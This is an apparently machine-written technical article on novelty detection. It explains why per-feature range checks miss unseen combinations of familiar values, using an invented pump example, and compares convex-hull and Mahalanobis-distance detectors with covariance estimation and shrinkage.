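# Marginal and joint novelty: why range checks on single features miss unseen combinations

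## What a range check sees and what it misses

In statistics and machine learning, a situation is jointly novel for a system if the system's past data contain no such combination of values, even if each value is familiar on its own. Joint novelty matters for any system built from past data and used on new cases, such as a model that predicts the course of a disease or the software of an automated car.

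Such a system works from a *state*, a description of the situation at one moment. Each entry, such as a speed, temperature or colour, is a *feature*. The *training data* are the states engineers used to fit or design the system. How the system behaves in states unlike these is largely unknown, so engineers often add a test that compares each new state with the training data before anyone relies on the output. The simplest such test is the *range check*, which passes a state if each feature, taken alone, lies within limits set from the training data.

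Engineers usually set the limits at each feature's smallest and largest training values. If a few odd readings might stretch those limits, they use percentiles instead, such as the 1st and 99th. Or they set the limits a fixed number of standard deviations either side of the mean, commonly three, which suits a feature with a bell-shaped distribution. Scikit-fingerprints' *BoundingBoxADChecker*, which helps chemists check whether a model's predictions apply to a new molecule, offers all three options. By default it uses the minimum and maximum and accepts a molecule only if every feature lies inside the limits, though the user can permit a number of violations. TensorFlow's data validation library checks whole batches of data in a similar way, comparing the minimum and maximum of a numerical feature with fixed bounds and the values of a text feature with a list of allowed ones.

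A range check with no permitted violations accepts a *box of ranges*, a rectangle with one side per feature.

### A pump with ten training states

Take an invented pump. Its pressure rises with its speed, and the training data consist of ten states.

| State | Speed (rpm) | Pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,150 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1,650 | 3.5 |
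| 6 | 1,800 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 2,000 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 2,200 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 2,350 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 6.0 |

Now the pump's readings are 2,350 rpm and 2.4 bar. Both values are in the table, the speed in state 9 and the pressure in state 2, so a range check passes both. But at that speed the pump has always delivered more than twice that pressure, so an engineer would suspect a leak.

When each feature is rescaled so that its range runs from 0 to 1, the training state nearest to the new state is state 5, at a straight-line distance of 0.54. Every training state is within about 0.20 of another training state.

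Other limits do not help. Three standard deviations either side of the mean give a box from about 200 to 3,290 rpm and from just below zero to 7.9 bar, which is wider than the data. The 10th and 90th percentiles (interpolating between neighbouring values) give a tighter box, but it excludes states 1 and 10, which are both ordinary, and still includes the suspected leak.

### Marginal and joint distributions

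The *marginal distribution* of a feature is the distribution of its values when all other features are ignored. The *joint distribution* is the distribution of the values of all features together, and *dependence* is whatever it contains beyond the marginal distributions. In the pump's case, the dependence is that pressure rises with speed.

Suppose someone reverses the pressure column, so that state 1 has 6.0 bar and state 10 has 2.0. Each column still holds the same ten numbers, so the marginal distributions and the limits under every recipe above stay the same. But the data now describe a pump whose pressure falls with speed, and its state 9 is 2,350 rpm at 2.4 bar. A range check gives the same result for that state on both pumps, even though the original pump has never been in it and the second pump was in it during training. Adjusting the limits can't fix this, because they contain no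 information about how pressure and speed depend on each other.

The *training support* is the region of feature space where training data occur with appreciable probability. For the pump, it is a narrow diagonal band inside the rectangle formed by the features' ranges. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) defines an intermediate region made up of all combinations of feature values that each occur somewhere in training. This region contains the training support and lies inside the box drawn from each feature's smallest value to its largest. The box can be larger than this region because a range includes the gaps between observed values. For example, if a machine has run only below 20 and above 60 degrees, a range check will pass it at 40.

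An optimiser may select states in the empty part of the box, so they need not be rare accidents. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) describes a linear model of disease progression, fitted to diabetes patients' records with ten variables. A commercial statistics program searched its default region, a box of ranges, for the model's highest prediction. It returned a patient with high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because LDL is part of the total. The point's leverage was 8.62, against a maximum of 0.18 in the training data. Leverage measures distance from the centre of the data, taking correlation into account, and is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. The program now has an option to control extrapolation, which JMP's *Statistical Details for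 Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025) documents.

### The same problem with categories

For categorical features, a range check becomes a list of known values, and it misses unseen combinations in the same way. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives the example of a network that has learned from blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, and is then shown a yellow circle. Yellow and circle each have positive probability in the training data, but the pair has probability zero.

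Their experiments held out pairs of shape and size in this way and tested seven image models, most of which did badly. One fully supervised model named both shape and size correctly in 100% of ordinary test images from a set of coloured 3D shapes, and in 0% of images with a held-out pair, after a correction for lucky guesses. Since the ordinary test images were also new to the model, the novelty of the pair must explain the drop.

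Newer models can do much better, at least on some pairs of features. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports on image generators that had to produce unseen pairs of colour and shape. With four shapes and eight colours, accuracy on held-out pairs was 38.4% when training covered a quarter of all pairs and 100% when it covered three quarters. For unseen pairs of shape and number of objects, however, generators trained on three quarters of the pairs got the shape right 10.0% of the time and the count right 46.4% of the time.

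### When an unseen combination is harmless

Some new states contain a new value, such as the pump at 3,000 rpm. This is *marginal novelty*, and a check against the minimum and maximum flags it. In other states, only the combination of values is new. That can matter when the features affect one another, as with the leak, but it is harmless when each feature acts independently of the rest.

A room with a heater and a lamp shows why the harmless case is harmless. Suppose the meter has read 0.3 kW with both off, 2.3 kW with only the heater on, and 0.4 kW with only the lamp on. Nobody has ever switched on both. The reading will be 2.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 2.4 kW, because the two draw power separately. In general, if an outcome has the additive form f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), then three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth:

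f(x₂, y₂) = f(x₂, y₁) + f(x₁, y₂) − f(x₁, y₁)

If the features interact, this sum is wrong by the size of the interaction, which cannot be calculated from the three known corners. If the features were two drugs instead of a heater and a lamp, and one drug strengthened the other, the error could hurt someone.

Even an additive model has to learn each feature's separate effect. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove that additive models can extrapolate to a new joint distribution if the marginal distributions stay similar and the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is nearly a copy of the others. The pump data fail the covariance condition badly, because speed and pressure have a correlation of 0.997. If the pump's bearings wore faster from state 1 to state 10, an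 engineer could not tell from the table whether speed or pressure was the cause. The engineer should expect heavy wear in the new state if the cause was speed, but light wear if it was pressure.

Predicting unseen combinations requires stronger assumptions when features interact. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses data in which only one drug or setting is active at a time to study what happens when several are active together. It calls the additive case straightforward, but to recover interactions it has to assume a particular form for them and for the way random noise enters. A more flexible model does not remove the need for such assumptions. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) cites work in which deep models of double perturbations, such as two genetic changes at once, failed to beat an additive baseline that by construction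 predicts no interaction.

Nam and colleagues found a similar divide in simulated navigation and robot tasks. They trained models to predict the effects of actions, such as pushing a T-shaped block to a target, then set new goals that kept positions and actions within familiar ranges but combined them in unfamiliar ways. When the models received true positions instead of camera images, planning held up or improved in free-movement tasks, such as steering around the block. It got worse in every task that required contact with an object, where prediction errors often grew ten- to a thousandfold. They also describe a weaker condition than additivity. If each quantity depends on only a few features, and those few stay within their joint training support, a correctly learned model can still work for a full combination that was absent from training.

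An unseen combination is a warning sign but does not prove an error. Whether it causes one depends on how the features interact, and a detector that uses only the features cannot determine this.

### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A detector can err by flagging an ordinary state (a *false alarm*) or by passing a novel one (a *miss*). Many detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the user picks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In their simulations, Ash and colleagues set a cautious threshold based on a distance that accounts for correlation. This kept false alarms below 5% but caused the detector to miss many points that broke the correlation only mildly.

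To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal point, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and 0.5 is chance. For the pump, let the score be the number of limits that a state violates, with limits at the minimum and maximum. The suspected leak scores 0 and so do all ten training states, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Score each state by its distance from the nearest other training state, and the leak comes out on top every time, for an AUROC of 1. (One anomaly is of course far too few to judge a detector by.)

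AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. If one state in 10,000 is novel and the detector flags 1% of ordinary states, operators get about 100 false alarms for every novel state, even if the detector catches every novel one. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues write that existing methods for validating machine learning data raise too many false alerts or need manual tuning. Range checks can add to these false alerts. With limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles, the check on each feature flags 2% of ordinary states, and checks on 50 independent features together flag about 64%.

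### Why range checks remain in use

Despite these limits, range checks need little memory or computation. For each feature, they store two numbers and make two comparisons per state. According to scikit-fingerprints' documentation, the method scales very well with both samples and features. An alarm such as "pressure above 6.0 bar" is also easier to interpret than a large distance in 50 dimensions, because a technician can see which gauge to check.

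Range checks need little data. If training states and new ordinary states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the chance that a new value of a feature falls outside the range of n earlier values is 2/(n + 1). That is 18% with ten states and 0.2% with a thousand. With a thousand states and 50 features, the total false alarm rate is at most 10%, regardless of how the features depend on each other. Learning that dependence is harder, since 50 features form 1,225 pairs.

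### Kinds of evidence

Three kinds of evidence address how much a range check misses in practice and whether joint measures do better. Mathematical results are exact, but they hold for idealised data, and someone still has to argue that a real machine resembles the ideal. In experiments with planted anomalies, researchers break the dependence between features on purpose and so know the right answer for every point, though their choice of what to plant can favour one detector over another. Comparisons on real datasets are less open to that objection, but their labels may not show whether an anomaly has an unusual value or only an unusual combination of values.

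Experiments with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, measure how an unfamiliar state affects behaviour. Industrial plants and hospitals supply operating records, but an event that nobody noticed may leave no trace in them. Failure reports, and the rules that regulators and engineers have written for automated driving, show which combinations have caused trouble or worried people enough to prohibit them. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports and rules unless someone has also counted the hours in which nothing went wrong.

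## Mathematical results on the empty space inside a box of ranges

The pump's training data fill only a narrow band of its box of ranges. The filled share usually shrinks as features are added, and for idealised data one can calculate how fast.

### Balls inside cubes

Rescale the features so that the box becomes a cube from −1 to 1 on every side, and suppose the training data form a round cloud. The largest ball that fits in the cube has radius 1 and touches the middle of every face. For d features its volume is π^(d/2) / Γ(1 + d/2), where Γ is the gamma function (for even d, this value of it is just the factorial of d/2). The cube's volume is 2^d, so the ball's share of the cube is

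share = π^(d/2) / (Γ(1 + d/2) · 2^d)

This fraction is π/4, or 79%, for two features. It is (π⁵/120)/1,024, or 0.25%, for ten features and about 2.5 in 100 million for 20.

The rest of the cube is in its corners. The middle of a face is always at distance 1 from the centre, but a corner is at distance √d, which is 1.4 for two features and 4.5 for 20. In a corner, every feature is at an extreme value, yet a range check passes the state.

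### Adding correlation

Now let the features be correlated, and measure each one in standard deviations from its mean. The cloud becomes an ellipsoid, a ball stretched in some directions and squeezed in others. If R is the correlation matrix, the table of all pairwise correlations with ones on its diagonal, the ellipsoid consists of the points x with

xᵀR⁻¹x ≤ c²

Along any one feature it reaches exactly from −c to c, because the diagonal entries of R are all 1. So it touches the same box whatever the correlations are. Its volume is that of a ball of radius c times the square root of R's determinant, and when we divide by the volume of the box, c cancels:

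ellipsoid's share = ball's share × √det R

Take ten features with every pairwise correlation equal to 0.9. Along the diagonal on which all ten rise together, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. In each of the nine directions at right angles to that diagonal it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The determinant is the product of these ten variances:

det R = 9.1 × 0.1⁹ = 9.1 × 10⁻⁹

√det R = 9.5 × 10⁻⁵

share = 0.0025 × 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁷

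That is about 2.4 in 10 million. The same steps give the other entries below.

| Features | Share of the box, no correlation | Share of the box, all correlations 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 34% |
| 3 | 52% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 2.4 in 10 million |
| 20 | 2.5 in 100 million | 3 in 10¹⁷ |

For the pump, with two features and a correlation of 0.997, the ellipse fills about 6% of the box.

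These shares exaggerate the emptiness somewhat, because an ellipsoid that just touches the box may leave out many ordinary states. Suppose ten features have a joint normal distribution, the many-feature version of the bell curve, and the limits are three standard deviations either side of the mean. The touching ellipsoid then holds only 47% of ordinary states. An ellipsoid that holds 99% has to be 1.6 times as wide in every direction, so it has 114 times the volume and sticks out of the box in places. Without correlation, this larger ellipsoid could fill up to 28% of the box, and the range check would describe the data tolerably well. With correlations of 0.9, it fills at most 3 parts in 100,000. Most of the empty space in this example therefore comes from the dependence between features, and much less from the roundness of the data cloud. If the features were independent and uniform, there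 would be no empty space, since the data would eventually fill the whole box.

### Ordinary states outside the box

A box can also be too small. A new ordinary value falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest and equally likely to be the smallest. It falls inside with probability

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

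With n = 1,000 training states, an ordinary new state has a 99.8% chance of falling within the training range on any one feature. But it has to pass on every feature, and with 100 independent features the probability is (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰, or 82%. About 18% of ordinary states therefore fail the minimum-to-maximum check. Reducing that to 1% would take about 20,000 training states. Dependence between features lowers the failure rate, to only 0.2% if all 100 features are copies of one another.

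So the same box can both accept too many inputs and reject too many. If an engineer makes every side of a 100-feature box 10% longer to reduce false alarms, its volume grows by a factor of nearly 14,000.

### The convex hull as a tighter boundary

The *convex hull* of the training data is the smallest convex region that contains every training state. For two features, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. A state lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training states, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Each feature of such an average lies between that feature's smallest and largest training values, so the hull always fits inside the box.

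The hull of the pump's ten states covers about 5% of the box, and the suspected leak is well outside the hull. When speed and pressure are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, pressure minus speed stays between −0.075 and 0 in training but is −0.8 for the leak. A range check tests each feature separately, whereas checking against the hull amounts to a range check on every weighted sum of the features, including this difference.

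The convex hull is an imperfect boundary, even with few features. If the data form a ring, the hull includes the hole in the middle. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to mixtures such as pesticides, notes that regions inside the hull may contain little or no data.

With many features, a convex hull check rejects nearly everything. *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) shows that if up to roughly 2^(d/2) points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, it is very likely that no point lies in the hull of the others. For 100 features, that is about 10¹⁵ points. If an engineer left any one training state out of a realistic dataset of this kind and tested it against the rest, a hull check would therefore reject it.

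The data set must be larger still for its hull to contain one particular new point. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) summarises the known thresholds. If the data are uniform in a cube, with d independent features, the hull covers almost none of the cube below about 2.14^d points and almost all of it above that. For 100 features, this threshold is about 10³³ points. For a ball, it is about d^(d/2). A sharper formula proved in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) implies that covering half of a 100-dimensional ball takes on the order of 10⁹³ points.

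Correlation does not change these numbers unless it is perfect. Stretching a cloud of points stretches its hull by the same amount, so a point outside the hull stays outside.

### The argument over extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined interpolation as predicting for samples inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation as predicting for samples outside it. They argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the hull. Image models still perform well, so being outside the hull does not by itself mean that a model will perform badly, despite the common claim that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

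"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" quotes Bárány and Füredi's threshold, in the form 2^(d/2)/d, as the number of points needed before a single new sample falls inside their convex hull. The threshold is for any one of the points to lie in the hull of the others, which takes far fewer points because each of them could be the one inside. The correct threshold for a new sample in a ball is far higher, so the error understates the paper's case that new samples in high dimensions almost always fall outside the hull.

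Their experiments do not depend on it. They passed images from three standard collections through networks and random projections with 512 outputs, then kept a small random subset of the outputs. With 10 outputs, 81 to 95% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, depending on the collection and the network. With 30 outputs, 0 to 22% did.

The number of samples needed can grow exponentially even when the data have few degrees of freedom. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al* (Wang, 2025) describes how such structure can emerge from statistical dependence among the features. Balestriero and colleagues found exponential growth in simulated data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. For the hull, the relevant dimension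 is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data, because points between two training points on an arc lie off the straight line that joins them.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) responded that the curved space the data occupy should be flattened before testing whether new points lie inside the convex hull of the training data. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 neurons, then compressed that layer's activity with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a few numbers. Eight numbers, or even four, kept enough information to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images were inside the hull.

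The two results are compatible because they measure the hull in different coordinates. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, concludes that both sides are probably right: most predictions are outside the hull in the original space but close to interpolation on the manifold. He expects networks to do poorly beyond the manifold.

But flattening can hide joint novelty. Suppose an engineer compresses the pump's two readings into one number, the position along the diagonal band. The leak, with high speed and low pressure, gets a position near the middle and passes, because the compression has discarded the one direction in which it differs from the training data. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes going beyond the data within the space they occupy from leaving that space. Running the pump at 3,000 rpm and 7.1 bar would continue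 the band, whereas the leak falls to one side of it. Compression can also cause false alarms. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that projecting data to two or three dimensions can make ordinary samples look out of distribution.

Another reply is that hull membership is the wrong criterion in any coordinates. When Bonnasse-Gahot kept 16 compressed dimensions, about half the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much better than hull membership did, although some distance measures failed for his weakest models. Even inside the hull, the classifier was more likely to get a test image wrong if it was far from any training image.

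*Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) reports similar evidence from chemistry, using models that predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. The study summarised each atom's surroundings with principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. With only 10 to 20 components, almost every test case was outside the hull, even when the models had learned from ordinary simulations of the same material. Many of the exceptions were exact copies of training cases. The models were still accurate. Their error correlated with the local density of training points instead, though the exact relationship varied with the material and the model. Image data may be similar, since *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) describes test images as outside the hull but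 not too far outside.

More recent work also addresses which space is relevant to the model. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) examines how a network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. By this definition, a test input is an extrapolation if it depends on directions of response that the training data did not cover. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised seven of the ten printed digits fairly well and the other three poorly. Accuracy was higher for digits whose printed and handwritten forms produced more similar responses. This approach may explain a model's errors better than the hull does, but unlike a range check, it requires access to the model's gradients.

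The convex hull is therefore a poor test for novelty in systems with many features. It catches the leak, but it would also flag almost every ordinary state of a 100-feature machine. A practical joint measure has to accept new states that are near the training data, even if they are not averages of training states.

### When the empty space matters

Knowing only that 99.99% of a box is empty isn't enough to predict how often a machine will enter the empty part. If new states come from the same distribution as the training data, 99% of them fall in the region that holds 99% of the distribution, however little of the box that region fills. The volumes also depend on the choice of scale, so measuring a feature by its logarithm would change every share in the table even though the states stayed the same.

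A changed environment can move states into the empty part of the box. In the earlier example of ten normal features with correlations of 0.9 and limits at three standard deviations, if the features become independent but each keeps its old distribution, a range check still passes 97% of states. But only about 1.4% of states now fall inside the ellipsoid that held 99% of the training distribution, so roughly 96% of all states are jointly novel and pass the range check. Real changes rarely remove every correlation, but a broken sensor or a leak can completely remove the dependence between two features.

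Optimisers go to the empty space by design. The largest value of a linear function over a box is always at a corner (or tied with one). Someone who asks for the highest speed at the lowest pressure within the pump's ranges gets 2,500 rpm at 2.0 bar, which is the emptiest corner. The search that Ash and colleagues describe produced its impossible patient in the same way. More complex models also leave an optimiser plenty of room to find inputs unlike the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept, and finds it far larger than the dimension of natural images of that concept. The paper connects this excess to adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to fool a network.

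Plans, like optimisers, can lead to unseen combinations. For example, a researcher may ask what would happen if people's exposure to one pesticide fell while their exposure to the others stayed the same. If the pesticides usually occur together, the question may concern a combination that nobody has experienced. *Everything all at once* describes a measure for such cases, the fraction of the planned shift that lies outside the hull.

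Even then the model may be right. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error bounds that hold when every test case is outside the training support, provided that the function is smooth enough and the test cases stay within a region fixed in advance. In low dimensions, error within the training distribution can shrink exponentially as data accumulate, but a method that keeps that rate outside the distribution becomes exponentially unstable, and a stable method improves much more slowly. An engineer would also need some reason to believe that the function is smooth, and may not have one when a pump starts to leak.

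## Mahalanobis distance and the number of samples it needs

The ellipsoids that measured the empty part of a box can also serve as a detector. Each one contains all states within a fixed *Mahalanobis distance* of the training mean, a measure that the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936. Let μ be the mean of the training distribution and Σ its *covariance matrix*, the table of each feature's variance and each pair's tendency to vary together. The squared distance of a state x is then

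D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

and the detector raises an alarm when D² exceeds a limit. (Process engineers plot the same quantity over time on T² charts.)

For two features, De Maesschalck, Jouan-Rimbaud and Massart (2000), in *The Mahalanobis distance*, rewrite this without matrices. If x and y are the two values in standard deviations from their means, and ρ is their correlation,

D² = x² + (y − ρx)² / (1 − ρ²)

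The first term depends only on x. In the second, ρx is the best linear prediction of y from x, and 1 − ρ² is the variance left in y once x is known. So the second term measures how far y is from the value predicted from x.

If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, 2) has D² = 4 + 0.04/0.19 = 4.2, and the point (2, −2) has D² = 4 + 14.44/0.19 = 80. A range check with limits at three standard deviations passes both. The usual 99% limit on D² is 9.2, which passes the first point and flags the second.

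The suspected leak in the pump has a D² of about 800, although neither of its readings is more than 1.2 standard deviations from the mean.

### Where the limit comes from

The sum x + y has variance 2(1 + 0.9) = 3.8, the difference x − y has variance 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance splits accordingly:

D² = (x + y)²/3.8 + (x − y)²/0.2

If the features have a joint normal distribution, each term is the square of an independent standard normal variable. The sum of d such squares, D², has a *chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom*, whose mean is d. For two features, the probability that D² exceeds t is e^(−t/2), which equals 1% at t = 9.2. For 50 features, ordinary states have an average D² of 50, and 99% of them have D² below 76.

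These limits assume normal data. For other distributions the mean of D² is still d, but the only general guarantee is that at most a fraction d/t of states exceed t. With two features, guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% would require a limit of 200, and the point (2, −2) would pass. Holding back some ordinary states when estimating the covariance and using them to set the limit is usually better. If the limit is the largest D² among 99 such states, the next ordinary state exceeds it with a probability of 1 in 100, whatever the distribution.

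### A range check in every direction

The Mahalanobis distance is also the largest deviation, in standard deviations, that a state shows along any linear direction. In symbols, as Debruyne, Höppner and colleagues (2017) write it in *Outlyingness*,

D(x) = max over a of |aᵀ(x − μ)| / √(aᵀΣa)

where a is a list of weights, one per feature. To see why, stretch and squeeze the data cloud until it has unit variance in every direction. The state's deviation from the mean is now an arrow of length D, and the direction in which an arrow reaches furthest is its own.

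The difference x − y is the weighted sum of x and y on which the point (2, −2) is most extreme. It equals 4 at that point and has a standard deviation of √0.2 ≈ 0.45, so the point is √80 ≈ 8.9 standard deviations from the mean. For (2, 2), no weighted sum is more than 2.1 standard deviations from its mean.

A limit of 9.2 on D² is therefore the same as requiring every weighted sum of the two features to lie within about three standard deviations of its mean. The convex hull check tests the same sums, but its limits are too tight when there are many features. Mahalanobis limits widen as features are added. For 100 features, the 99% limit allows 11.7 standard deviations in every direction, so ordinary states still pass.

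The wider limits make the detector less sensitive. Suppose a fault moves a 100-feature machine by five standard deviations in one direction, which involves two features, and leaves all other directions normal. The fault raises the average D² from about 100 to about 125, but the limit is 136, so roughly three out of four such states pass. A check on the two affected features alone would probably have caught them.

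An alarm from a Mahalanobis distance in 100 dimensions is hard to interpret. To help interpret it, the engineer can compute the direction in which the point is most unusual, which is proportional to Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and see which features have large weights. Debruyne and colleagues also propose a version that sets most of the weights to zero.

### What the covariance matrix costs

Engineers don't know Σ exactly, so they estimate it from n training states. For d features, Σ has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 3 for two features, 1,275 for 50 and about 2 million for 2,000.

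If n is at most d, the covariance estimate has no inverse, as Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006) prove in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*. The n deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. At least one direction in the d-dimensional space therefore has no variance, and the formula for D² would divide by zero.

A somewhat larger n makes the matrix invertible but not accurate. By chance, the training states vary too little in some directions, and inversion turns a variance that is slightly too small into a weight that may be much too large. For normal data, the estimated inverse is on average (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) times the true one. The estimated mean is also slightly off, which adds a factor of 1 + 1/n. Hartlap and colleagues show that the two estimates are independent, so the factors multiply, and the expected squared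 distance of a fresh ordinary state is

E[D²] = d × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

For 50 features this gives the following averages. The last column is the share of new ordinary states that exceed the chi-squared limit of 76. This share should be 1%.

| Training states | Average D² of a fresh ordinary state | False alarms at the 99% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 375 | over 99% |
| 100 | 104 | 83% |
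| 200 | 68 | 27% |
| 500 | 56 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 2.5% |
| Covariance known | 50 | 1% |

Testing the detector on its own training data hides the problem. The average D² of the training states is always d(n − 1)/n, which is just under 50 in every row. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) repeats a rule of thumb that the distances of training states roughly follow a chi-squared distribution once n and n − d both exceed 30. A sample of 100 states with 50 features satisfies that rule, yet the detector would flag most new ordinary states.

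For normal data, the F distribution gives a corrected limit, because the D² of a new state is a multiple of an F-distributed variable. Statistical software provides the percentiles. With the pump's ten states, the 99% limit rises from 9.2 to 21, and the leak at 800 is still far outside it. With 50 features, the limit rises to 111 if there are 200 training states and to more than 1,200 if there are only 60.

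This restores the false alarm rate but not the ability to detect shifts. When the covariance is known, a shift of 5.1 standard deviations raises the average D² of shifted states to the limit. The required shift is 5.7 standard deviations with 200 training states and about 11 with 60. Multiplying the estimated inverse by (n − d − 2)/(n − 1), as Hartlap and colleagues recommend, does not restore detection either. Farina, Guidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* that random errors in the individual entries remain after this correction.

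Keeping the inflation to 10% takes about eleven training states per feature, or roughly 570 states for 50 features. For larger d, this ratio is too low if one relies on the chi-squared limit, because the standard deviation of D² is only √(2d). With 2,000 features and 20,000 states, the average D² of an ordinary state is 2,222 instead of 2,000, an error of 3.5 standard deviations.

All of these figures are for independent training states. A thousand readings taken during one minute of steady running contain much less information than a thousand taken over a year.

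### How far out a state must be

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) measured the effect in simulations. They drew training and test points from the same normal distribution with uncorrelated features, fitted the mean and covariance to the training points, and compared the distances of the training and test points. The numbers of features and points matched those of a common image network, which describes each picture by about 2,000 numbers and may have 5,000 pictures per class.

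They concluded that with 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, the detector recognises a novel point only if its measured distance D is above 62, or above 50 with 20,000 training points. If the covariance were known, an ordinary point would be at about √2,000 ≈ 45. By the formula above, ordinary points outside the training set are at about 58 and 47 respectively, so a novel point has to be farther out than those to be detected.

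They also planted novel points by shifting the mean. At 5,000 training points, a shift of 8 standard deviations was nearly undetectable, while a shift of 32 was easy to detect. More data would only partly improve detection of the smaller shift. It adds 64 to D², which has a standard deviation of about 63 across ordinary points, so the AUROC would be only about 0.76 even with the true covariance.

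In another test, with 2,000 training points in two clusters and 2,000 features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to about 0.5, while a nearest-neighbour method stayed above 0.8. Having as many training points as features is close to the worst case for the Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse.

One of their simulations is more encouraging for joint novelty. They gave 1,000 of the 2,000 features pairwise correlations of 0.5 in training and left the features of the novel points uncorrelated. The statistic they used to measure the gap between novel and ordinary points rose from 95 to 1,278, while the shift stayed at 8 and the number of training points at 20,000. A state that breaks many correlations at once deviates a little in hundreds of directions, and the squares of these deviations add up to a large D². The lost correlations add about 1,000 to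 the average D², compared with 64 for the shift.

### Shrinkage and ridge terms

When more data are unavailable, engineers can stabilise the estimate by mixing it with a simpler matrix. *Shrinkage* replaces the sample covariance S by

(1 − α)S + αmI

where I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance of the features and α is between 0 and 1. The result always has an inverse if α is positive. In 2004 Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula that estimates the best α from the data, and many current detectors use it. One example is the object detector in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026).

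Shrinkage weakens the correlations that the detector needs to find joint novelty. The squared distances for the two points from the start of this section change as follows.

| α | D² of (2, 2) | D² of (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

At α = 1 the detector measures straight-line distance and treats the two points alike. Ledoit and Wolf's formula gives the α that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, so a detector using that α could still miss a weak violation.

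A *ridge term* adds a constant λ to every variance, giving S + λI. Up to a scale factor, this is the same family of matrices, except that the user chooses λ. The choice matters most in directions where the training data hardly vary. Suppose two standardised sensors always agreed in training, so their correlation is exactly 1. The point (2, −2) then has a D² of 80 if λ is 0.1 and 8 if λ is 1.

The chi-squared limit no longer applies after either change. *On Mahalanobis distance in functional settings* (2018) shows that one regularised distance for curves is distributed as a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. Setting the limit from the distances of held-out states is simpler in practice.

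Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested shrinkage on requests to chatbots in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. A language model turned each request into 768 numbers, and the detector had to recognise requests of an unknown type. With 60 training requests, five of each type, the AUROC was 0.85 without shrinkage and 0.94 with α = 0.1. When they estimated the covariance from about 30,000 requests but still trained the language model on 60, the AUROC was 0.99, so most of the difficulty was in estimating the covariance from so few requests.

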